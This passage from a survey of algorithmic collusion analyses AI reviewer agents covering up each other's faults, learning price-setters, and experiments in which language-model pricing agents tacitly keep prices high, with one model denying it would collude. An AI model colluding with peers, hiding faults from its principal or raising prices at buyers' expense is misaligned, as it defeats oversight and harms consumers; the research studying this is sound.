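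The assumption that the principal knows the stakes is harder to satisfy. A company can estimate what losing a contract costs a supplier, but it may not know how much an AI agent would give up to avoid a bad review, or whether there is a definite amount. Rose and colleagues' doubts about whether language models have coherent preferences apply here too. An agent with nothing at stake has no motive to suppress a report, but a reward for reporting wouldn't influence it either. Training that scores agents on approved work could give them something like a stake, but no contract would show how large it is.

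Repeated dealings are the substitute for side payments that economists understand best. Suppose two agents review each other's work in every round, and each finds a fault in the other's work one time in ten. A reported fault again costs the agent responsible 100, and the agent that reports it receives a reward R. An agent that keeps quiet gives up R now, but as long as both keep quiet, each avoids an average loss of 0.1 × (100 − R) in every later round. If one report ends the arrangement for good, reporting is worthwhile when

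R ≥ 0.1 × (100 − R) × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. With a reward of 60, the agents can sustain the cover-up if δ is above about 0.94.

| What the reviewer could get for keeping quiet | Smallest reward that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any positive amount |
| A side payment that loses 40% of its value | 60 |
| Future favours, with a δ of 0.90 | about 47 |
| Future favours, with a δ of 0.99 | about 91 |
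| The same leniency from an identical copy | 100 |

Favours can therefore bind patient agents that meet often more strongly than costly bribes can. This holds only if each agent remembers who reported it, or at least recognises its partner. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can easily reset, copy or modify AI agents, and argue that punishments lose credibility when identities aren't stable. They are discussing sanctions imposed by a platform, but an agent's threat to retaliate against a partner loses credibility for the same reason. If the company replaces one of the two agents after every round, the agents can't return each other's favours.

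Identical copies might not need a history to collude, because each is likely to choose what the other chooses. Idowu and colleagues also expect agents built on the same model to converge in this way, but they do not model it for reviewers. The last row of the table shows the strongest case, in which both copies follow the same rule whether they are doing the work or reviewing it. If they cover up faults, neither gains or loses anything, whereas if they report them, each gains R for every fault it reports and loses 100 for every fault of its own. Covering up is therefore better for any reward below 100, even if the two copies meet only once. A copy that treats its partner's behaviour as fixed would instead report for any positive reward. Which of these descriptions fits a language model is conjecture.

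A reviewer that shares the worker's training can also approve bad work without intending to be lenient, because it misses the same errors. Rewarding it for reporting bad work would not fix this, so the company would do better to use a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

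## Proofs and simulations of learning price-setters

Researchers have studied which of the many possible prices learning software reaches by proving where some classes of algorithm end up and by having others compete in simulated markets for millions of rounds. Some results are also relevant to how well an agent serves its own principal.

### Two kinds of regret

Most of the proofs use regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned with different prices. Suppose two shops sell the same download, which costs nothing to supply, to two buyers per round. Both buyers go to the cheaper shop, or one to each if the prices are equal. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 5. A monopolist would charge 5 and earn 10 per round. The competitive price is 1 or 2, because when both shops charge 2, each earns 2, and a shop that cut its price to 1 would still earn 2.

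Now suppose that over five rounds both shops charge 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The table shows one shop's profit and what it would have earned at other prices if its rival's prices had stayed the same.

| Round | Price at both shops | Actual profit | Always charging 2 | Always charging 3 | Always charging 4 | Charging 4 instead of 5, and 2 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
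| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 26 |

External regret compares the actual profit with that of the best single price, used in every round. No single price would have earned more than the shop's actual 18 (always charging 1 or always charging 5 would have earned 10), so its external regret is zero. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, compares the actual profit with what the shop would have earned by replacing each price separately with its best alternative. The shop could have earned 26 this way (last column), so its swap regret is 8, or 1.6 per round. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains the difference intuitively. A seller that charges different prices in different rounds reveals that it could tell those rounds apart, and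 its swap regret is low only if it made full use of that information.

An algorithm has vanishing regret, or "no regret", if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever its rivals do. A standard example is exponential weights, which chooses each price with a probability that grows exponentially with the profit that price would have earned so far. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound Hartline gives limits its average external regret to about 3% of the highest possible profit per round. Programmers can build an algorithm with vanishing swap regret by combining such learners, one for each price.

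### What low regret does to prices

If two sellers of an identical product have the same costs and both have vanishing swap regret, their prices fall to the competitive level. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* for any demand that doesn't rise with the price. In the example, a shop that charges 5 sells only when its rival also charges 5, so charging 4 would double its sales in those rounds. A shop with vanishing swap regret can't keep missing that gain, so it stops charging 5. The same reasoning then rules out 4 and 3. It doesn't rule out 2, because cutting the price to 1 would double the shop's sales but halve its price, leaving it no better off.

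Vanishing external regret is a weaker guarantee. Two shops that repeated the five rounds in the table forever would have no external regret, yet each would earn 3.6 per round, or 36% of a monopolist's profit. Maiti and colleagues calculate that such sellers can earn at most about 37% each when the possible prices are close together. The theorem shows only that some pair of no-regret algorithms would behave like this. Exponential weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based, which means they almost never choose a price whose average past profit would have been clearly lower than another's. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves that when the sellers are alike, such algorithms end at or next to the competitive price, including under logit demand.

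Prices also depend on the number of sellers. With two, a seller with vanishing swap regret cannot guarantee low prices by itself, because its rival may have only vanishing external regret. With three or more, two sellers with vanishing swap regret are enough to lower the price for everyone. If all the sellers have only vanishing external regret, the most they can earn falls exponentially as their number grows, and Maiti and colleagues calculate that it is negligible with more than five sellers.

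Both kinds of regret hold the rivals' prices fixed. In the four-seller market, a seller that keeps its price at 2.05 under a grim trigger therefore has high regret, even if cutting its price would have started a price war that cost its principal more than the cut gained.

### High prices without threats

Economists have usually attributed high prices among competitors either to threats of punishment or to sellers that fail to maximise profit. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that high prices can arise without either. In their model, one seller installs a no-regret learner, and a second seller then chooses a pricing method that does well against it. The sellers have no supply costs, and buyers will pay up to 1.

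Suppose the second seller draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round and ignores its rival. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles on 0.50. The learner earns 0.25 per round, the second seller earns 0.125, and buyers pay an average of 0.375, although the competitive price is close to zero.

The second seller can earn more by choosing its random prices carefully. In the best version, it charges close to 1 in a little over a third of the rounds and spreads its other prices between about 0.37 and 1. The learner could then earn nearly the same at any price in that range, and a small adjustment makes 0.98 its best choice. The learner sells at 0.98 whenever the second seller charges more, and the second seller sells in the other rounds. Each earns about 0.36, and buyers pay about 0.73 on average.

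If the learner has vanishing swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. Both sellers benefit at buyers' expense. The second seller's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so there is no threat, and a law against threats in pricing software would not cover this pair of algorithms.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call such prices "near monopoly", but their proofs guarantee only a fixed share of the monopoly price, about 1% for random pricing. They got the figure of 0.73 from calculations, which they repeated for up to 200 price levels. They prove similar results for logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences.

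The second seller has very high regret. With the learner at 0.98, a price of 0.97 would have won every sale and earned 0.97 per round instead of 0.36, though only until the learner reacted. Hartline counts a seller as competitive only if its swap regret vanishes, so he classes this one as uncompetitive. Auditors can use the same standard as a test.

### The Q-learning experiments

Most simulations use Q-learning, following Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates, written Q(s, p), for every situation s and every price p it could charge. In their study, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. Each estimates the total discounted profit from charging p now and the best-looking price in every later round. After each round, the seller updates the one estimate it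 has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation],

where α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5.00. The seller earns 0.34, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.00. The bracket comes to 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00, or 6.04, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 6.04, or about 5.16.

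The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by charging a random one. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the chance of exploring falls to about 2% after a million rounds and keeps falling. They treated learning as finished once neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The market was the two-seller logit market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. The programs contained no instruction to cooperate. The sellers reached a collusion index (Δ) of 0.85 in the main experiment, and between about 0.7 and 0.9 depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

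Calvano and colleagues then tested what kept the price high. They forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The first seller usually lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut, so Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for undercutting.

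The result is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. The average price was 1.78, which would give a Δ of about 0.87 if both sellers charged it. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices, typically within about five rounds. The cut gained 0.035 at first but then cost 0.208 in discounted profit, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

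Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found high prices when Q-learning sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices and each sees its rival's current price before choosing its own. The sellers often settled on a constant high price when there were few possible prices. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the other followed. Buyers in such a market see frequent price cuts but still pay more than the competitive price on average.

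### Is the price war a punishment?

The forced price cut is the main evidence that Q-learning sellers sustain high prices by strategy, and several researchers have challenged it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that programs can produce the same sequence of cut, response and recovery without forming an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. To establish that cheating doesn't pay, researchers would have to check every way of cheating, not just a cut that lasts one round.

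Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*, forced a seller to raise its price instead and found that a price war still followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same in 960 of their 1,024 pairs, where the rival responded to a price rise by cutting its own price to about 1.51 on average. A punishment scheme could in principle react to any departure from the agreed price, but a scheme that protects a high price has little obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more.

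The recovery afterwards may also be weak evidence of strategy. In 89% of the pairs, the sellers ended up with the same prices from all 225 possible starting situations, so they would have returned to those prices after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even without learning, pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their starting prices 70% of the time. Training made the return quicker and more reliable, and usually led the sellers to return to a high price.

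Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also held the rival's learned behaviour fixed and calculated a seller's most profitable plan against it, allowing for price cuts that last several rounds. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's own learned behaviour, so the rival's response deterred the single-round cut but not better-designed ones. When the trained sellers faced a program that would keep its price high until undercut and then punish forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds.

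Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They pointed to the sellers' response to price cuts and to the fact that the high prices depend on how much the sellers value future profit, as one would expect if fear of later losses kept them from cheating. Their original study had also found that about half of the pairs were in equilibrium along the prices they actually charged. Part of the disagreement comes from how long the sellers had trained. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was smaller but still 10.4%.

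Despite the high profits in these results, a seller's agent that could earn 10% to 17% more against its present rival is not maximising its principal's profit. It misses the extra profit because it has never tried the better plan, or has tried it too rarely to learn its value. Nothing indicates that it holds back to benefit the rival.

### How learning errors keep prices high

If punishment isn't what keeps the sellers' prices high, the most likely explanation is that they misjudge what a price cut would earn. Q-learning assumes that a seller's profit and its next situation depend only on its current situation and the price it chooses. This assumption fails when a rival is also learning, because the same price can earn a lot one week and little the next.

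In the download example, suppose the two shops' prices happen to move together. Each shop earns 5 when both charge 5, 4 when both charge 4 and 3 when both charge 3. A shop that records only these profits concludes that 5 is the best price, because it never finds out that it would earn 8 by charging 4 while its rival charges 5. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2023) analyses how such correlated errors can arise among sellers that remember no past prices and so cannot punish a rival. The paper calls this effect spontaneous coupling.

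The error should disappear if the shop also works out what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) tested this with Q-learning sellers designed to maximize only immediate profit. Prices stayed high when the sellers updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, but became competitive when they used the profits that every price would have earned. A real seller can make this calculation only if it sees its rivals' prices and knows how buyers respond to them, and many sellers don't have that information.

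More exploration is another remedy. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied algorithms that buy electricity, store it in batteries and sell it later. They attributed the apparently collusive results to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. In a later study with Tchakarov, they found that Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. But exploration costs money because a random price is usually a bad one. A firm that limits exploration to protect short-term profit may keep its prices high without intending to.

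Better estimates of demand don't necessarily solve the problem. Many firms estimate how sales depend on price and then charge the price that looks best. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this procedure can systematically raise prices if the demand model is wrong, even when the firms' algorithms are not exactly synchronised. The sellers don't need to remember each other's behaviour or learn to make threats.

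Simulated traders in the same kind of market can learn to hold back through either punishment or error. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that use Q-learning and have private information about an asset's value. The more aggressively they trade on it, the faster the price reveals what they know, so they earn more jointly if they all hold back. When there was little random trading by others, they learned to hold back by punishing suspicious price movements, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model. When there was a lot, they held back because they shared a learning error: they mistook bad luck for a bad strategy and stopped trying aggressive trades that had lost money. In both cases the speculators earned more than under competition, at the expense of those they traded with, and prices reflected less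 of what they knew.

### Why the definition of collusion matters

Harrington and many other economists reserve the word "collusion" for schemes of reward and punishment, so they would not apply it to sellers that keep prices high by mistake. Abada and co-authors object that the high prices harm consumers, whatever produces them. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner follow them in using the term for any lasting high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

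What the high prices are called matters little to buyers, but their cause matters to anyone trying to lower them. If a pricing algorithm overcharges because it never learned what a price cut would earn, the firm using it would profit from better software, and prices may fall as firms upgrade. If a credible threat of punishment keeps the price high, better software may make the threat work more reliably. Better optimisation would also fail to lower prices in the example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, because each seller already earns as much as it can against the other.

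The cause of the high prices also determines what we can infer from the experiments about AI agents in general. If two sellers detect and punish cheating, they have something like a joint strategy, and it is reasonable to ask whether similar agents could use one against a shared principal. The support for that worry is much weaker if the sellers just have the same blind spot. The Q-learning results establish that independent learners can keep prices high without instructions, but not that they do so through effective threats of punishment.

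### How long it takes

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed around 1.5 million rounds to learn. If sellers changed their prices every 15 minutes, as one of Amazon's pricing tools allows, that would take about 43 years, and they would charge random prices for much of that time.

Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but sellers trained with one partner do badly with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different training runs, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and it recovered only partly after tens of thousands of further rounds. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that such sellers return to competitive prices on average if they can't keep learning. But they also found that high prices survived a change of partner when each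 seller's table depended only on its own last price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the usual tables and found that prices were 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level before they swapped partners, and 13% afterwards.

Faster algorithms weaken the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes learners more advanced than Q-learning that reach collusive prices far sooner in some runs, where each seller's behaviour is a best response to the other's. The paper also explains that Q-learning is slow partly because a rival can't punish anyone while it is charging random prices, so a seller can't yet learn the value of restraint.

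### Standard learners against each other

Q-learning is popular with researchers, but there is little evidence that firms use it to set prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other standard learners as a benchmark for their experiments with language models. They paired each learner with every other and with a copy of itself, which gave 28 markets, and ran each market ten times for ten million rounds. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller won all the buyers.

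One of the seven learners, UCB (upper confidence bound), charges the price with the highest estimated payoff after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. In the other, PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, faced a learner that chose the best response to its rival's recent prices, and the price settled almost halfway between cost and the ceiling. Five of the seven markets with UCB also became competitive, but when UCB faced a copy of itself, the price stayed at 93% of the ceiling.

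Two UCB sellers can keep prices high because the algorithm is deterministic. Identical copies with the same history choose the same price in each round, so neither collects data on what undercutting the other would earn. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found in *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion* that UCB sellers' experiments can become correlated in this way when their profits contain little random noise. In tests by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, which included logit demand, UCB's high prices largely disappeared with more than three sellers, and prices quickly became competitive when UCB faced a different algorithm.

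Learning price-setters can also take a long time to reach competitive prices. Their speed depends on whether they use their rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

| Learners that make this calculation | Rounds until prices stay competitive | Time with a price change every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | within 10,000 | within about 3½ months |
| One | about 50,000 (median) | about 17 months |
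| Neither | about 600,000 (median) | about 17 years |

The objection that collusion takes too long to learn therefore applies to competition too. Buyers could pay high prices for years while simple algorithms explore, even if those algorithms eventually compete. Bichler and colleagues' results are also specific to identical products, where undercutting is most rewarding, while Calvano and colleagues studied sellers of differentiated products.

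### Which software would firms choose?

Luo and colleagues asked whether firms would pick software that colludes if they knew how it performed against the alternatives. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the differentiated market and sorted the sellers by how well they colluded with their partners and how well they withstood a rival that exploited them. A firm could choose a type of seller and how fast it would keep learning. The sellers then met new opponents for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

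When costs were equal, firms could do best by choosing collusive software. In one equilibrium, both firms chose programs that colluded well, were easy to exploit and learned quickly, and these pairs reached a Δ of about 0.7. In another, firms chose at random among several types, and Δ was about 0.5. These programs had never interacted before, so high prices do not require training together if the programs keep learning fast enough. Pairs that had trained together reached a Δ above 0.8. Programs whose initial estimates of future profit were low colluded less.

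The result changed when one seller's unit cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1. The low-cost seller's most profitable choice was then software that priced competitively and hardly adapted, and high prices no longer lasted. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers had trained together with identical settings rather than each choosing its own software.

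## Market experiments with language models

Q-learning sellers need roughly 1.5 million rounds of trial and error to reach high prices. A language model can skip this stage because its training on a vast amount of text lets it suggest a plausible price in the first round. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, or about three days at one price change every 15 minutes. Most later experiments build on their set-up.

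### The standard set-up

Each seller has its own agent. In every round, the agent receives a prompt with four parts:

1. an instruction to maximise the seller's long-run profit
2. the cost of a unit and a price that no customer would exceed
3. a table of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit
4. the plans and insights that the agent wrote down in the previous round, which serve as its memory

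The agent then explains its reasoning, rewrites its notes and sets a price. It isn't told the demand formula or whether its rival is a person or a program. The prompt doesn't mention cooperation or price wars, and the agents interact only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues first had five models price a product without any competitors. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs, so they used it in the main experiment. That experiment compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume.

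Both prompts led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index (Δ) was about 0.55. With the warning about profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.93. Agents already knew without the reminder that undercutting sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked agents given the warning whether it does, all 20 answers were yes.

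A shop owner could therefore raise prices by adding a harmless-looking sentence to the model's prompt. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the problem either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

The August 2026 version of the study repeats the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Δ averaged 0.43, with a median of 0.60, so the effect was still present after two years of progress but was no stronger.

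The wording of the prompt also mattered in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competing bidders would offer the full value, and the agents did almost exactly that when their prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often. When the prompt instead mentioned that lower winning bids bring more profit, the agents kept about 23% of the item's value between them, at the auctioneer's expense.

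Instructions can also push prices too low. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. The average price over five runs fell to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. Each seller would earn about 0.02 per round at that price, according to the demand formula. That is a tenth of its profit under competition, so few sellers would choose such an instruction. Prohibiting collusion may also not work everywhere, since Lee reports that a prohibition in the prompt failed to reduce it in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

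### Markets with models from four companies

The four models in Lee's experiment were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model in September 2026, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. The agents saw the last 20 rounds and could keep two notes of up to 40 words each.

Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. In four of the markets, one model ran all four firms. In six, two models ran two firms each, and in the last, four models ran one firm each. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

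| Market | Price | Δ | Δ for each model's firms | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | | 19 of 20 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | Gemini 0.88, Claude 0.95 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | Gemini 0.59, DeepSeek 0.87 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | Claude 0.27, DeepSeek 0.39 | 16 |
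| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 | 5 |

When all firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Firms using Gemini captured 72%, and firms using DeepSeek captured 24%. The DeepSeek figure is an average over runs, half of which ended near the competitive price and half at prices between 1.60 and 2.20.

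The GPT-only markets have a negative Δ because their prices were mostly too high. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. On average, buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. The same was true of the Gemini-only markets, where prices stuck at 3.00 in four runs.

Those four runs settled at their opening price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both models usually lowered their prices over about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. Lee argues that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets because it starts and stops at the highest price, while its rivals settle near it. GPT and its rivals kept reacting to each other. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

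Lee measured the effect of mixing models by comparing each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. The Gemini and DeepSeek market had a Δ of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48. The market with all four models had a Δ of 0.02, compared with 0.40. These differences are large, but none of the differences for the seven mixtures was statistically significant on the main test after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. The four-model market was still significantly less collusive on a secondary test. Overall, the mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that models differ from each other than that mixing them lowers prices.

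### Does a high price harm the agent's own principal?

Gemini raised prices more than Claude or DeepSeek but earned less than either when it competed with them. When competing against DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek more customers, and the Gemini agents rarely closed the gap.

The firms that used Gemini still earned more than they would have under competition, with an average Δ above zero in all four mixed markets. In the market with DeepSeek, their Δ of 0.59 corresponds to a profit of about 0.15 per round, compared with 0.08 at competitive prices. If those two firms had also used DeepSeek, the market would have been DeepSeek-only, and each firm in that market earned about 0.11. The Gemini agents therefore increased their principals' profits, but increased the rivals' profits more. Lee likens this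 to price leadership among human firms, where a leader keeps the price high and followers sell more by charging slightly less.

An agent can earn more than it would under competition and still earn less than it could have. By the demand formula, a Gemini firm would have earned about 12% more by lowering its price from 1.85 to match DeepSeek's 1.79, if no rival reacted. DeepSeek might well have reacted, since it responded to new undercutting more often than Gemini or Claude did. Gemini therefore gave up a modest profit at most, and nothing suggests that it did so to benefit a rival.

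GPT harmed its principals. Its firms earned less than the competitive profit in three of the four mixed markets. Against DeepSeek, they earned about 0.02 per round, less than a third of the competitive level. In every pairing, they would have earned more by using the same model as their rivals. Lee attributes the low profits to bad timing, because GPT tended to price above its rivals just after they had cut their prices and below them just after they had raised them. The GPT agents almost never wrote about cooperation in their notes. They were more likely bad at pricing than disloyal, though an observer who saw only high prices and a firm losing profit to its rivals might suspect otherwise.

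The GPT-4 experiments show the same pattern as the Gemini markets. Fish and colleagues gave two competing agents different prompts. The agent whose prompt included the warning about profitability charged more and earned less than its rival, but both earned more than they would have under competition.

### Fear of price wars

Researchers disagree about whether Q-learning sellers keep prices high by threatening each other. Fish and colleagues found some evidence that threats help keep prices high among language model agents. Their agents wrote about avoiding price wars, and adding such a remark to an agent's notes made it raise its price slightly. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, an agent also charged about 1 cent less on average after its rival had charged 10 cents less. Because the agents adjusted gradually, a permanent cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price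 by about 2 cents.

This is a mild punishment. By the demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from the monopoly level of 1.93 to 1.66 would earn about 0.39 per round, up from 0.34, even after its rival responded to that extent. On these figures undercutting would have been profitable, although an average can hide a few severe price wars. The agents may have held their prices because they expected retaliation that mostly would not have come.

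In Lee's markets, retaliation became rare once prices had settled. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Afterwards, Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. High prices lasted because the agents had stopped experimenting, and perhaps also because the risk of retaliation deterred price cuts. A rival that kept testing small cuts could have exploited them, as DeepSeek did to some extent.

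### Why studies disagree about differences between agents

Lee found no general tendency for different models to collude less, but Keppo and colleagues concluded that collusion is fragile when agents differ. Their agents ran on a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and set prices in a two-seller market. Each prompt stated a discount factor, and each run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They averaged the results over ten runs per pairing.

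| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one with δ = 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two agents with δ = 0 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

Lee gives different models the same instructions and data, while Keppo and colleagues mostly give the same model different instructions or data. In the test closest to Lee's, Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one. This hardly changed the price, which agrees with Lee's result.

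Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two patient agents, but Lee would compare it with the average of a patient pair and an impatient pair. That average price is 1.64, 2 cents above the mixed pair's 1.62. Most of the price fall therefore comes from replacing a patient agent with an impatient one, and little comes from the agents' difference in patience. The same check isn't possible for differences in data access, because Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked data on their rival's prices.

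Whether a difference in patience appears to weaken collusion also depends on whether collusion is measured by price or by profit. Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, while one patient and one impatient agent charged 2.00, so the difference in patience weakened collusion as measured by price. But 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price of 1.93 that many buyers stay away. If both sellers charged the average price, Δ would be about 0.14 at 2.31 and 0.96 at 2.00. The mixed pair's lower price was better for buyers but also far more profitable for the sellers, and it was still above the monopoly level.

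Telling an agent to be impatient does not always change its prices. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69. The theory of repeated games would predict this if the agents' discount factor, the weight they give to future profit, stayed above the threshold for collusion, which is about 0.39 for the monopoly price in this market. An instruction to ignore the future entirely is much stronger.

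When agents differed in patience or data, neither principal did worse than under competition. In a typical run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. Under the demand formula, the patient agent would earn about 0.26 per round and the impatient one 0.30, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. In a run with unequal data, the agent that could see its rival's prices noticed that the rival stayed at 1.60 and settled on 1.55 for its own price. It would earn about 0.28 and its rival 0.25.

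Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a trained Q-learning seller. The two never settled on a price, and after 1,000 rounds the lower of their two prices was 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning seller kept learning. The researchers attribute this to incompatible algorithms. However, prices also fall most of the way to the competitive level when Q-learning sellers from different training runs meet, so the result may be due as much to the unfamiliar partner as to the different algorithm.

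With more sellers, collusion weakened less than the reported figures suggest. The average price was 2.00 with three patient agents and 1.63 with four. With five, prices never settled, so the figure used is the lowest price in the market, 1.51. Keppo and colleagues report increases of 36%, 11% and 3%, all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Measured against the competitive prices for three, four and five sellers (1.37, 1.33 and 1.31), the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%.

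### How the model is connected to the market

What a firm shows a language model and how often the model sets a price can determine the outcome, even when the model stays the same. Bichler and colleagues showed this by running Gemini 3 Flash in two main ways.

- **Price by price:** The model sees each recent round, including its rival's prices, and names one price for the next round. This is close to the design of Fish and colleagues.
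- **From summaries:** The model sees only a summary of how each of its own prices has performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and software draws the actual prices from that distribution.

The products were identical, so the cheaper seller won all the buyers. Most standard learning algorithms eventually reach competitive prices in this market. Two agents that priced round by round kept prices high, and buyers received 15% of the gains from trade. Two agents that worked from summaries drove prices close to cost, and buyers received 95%.

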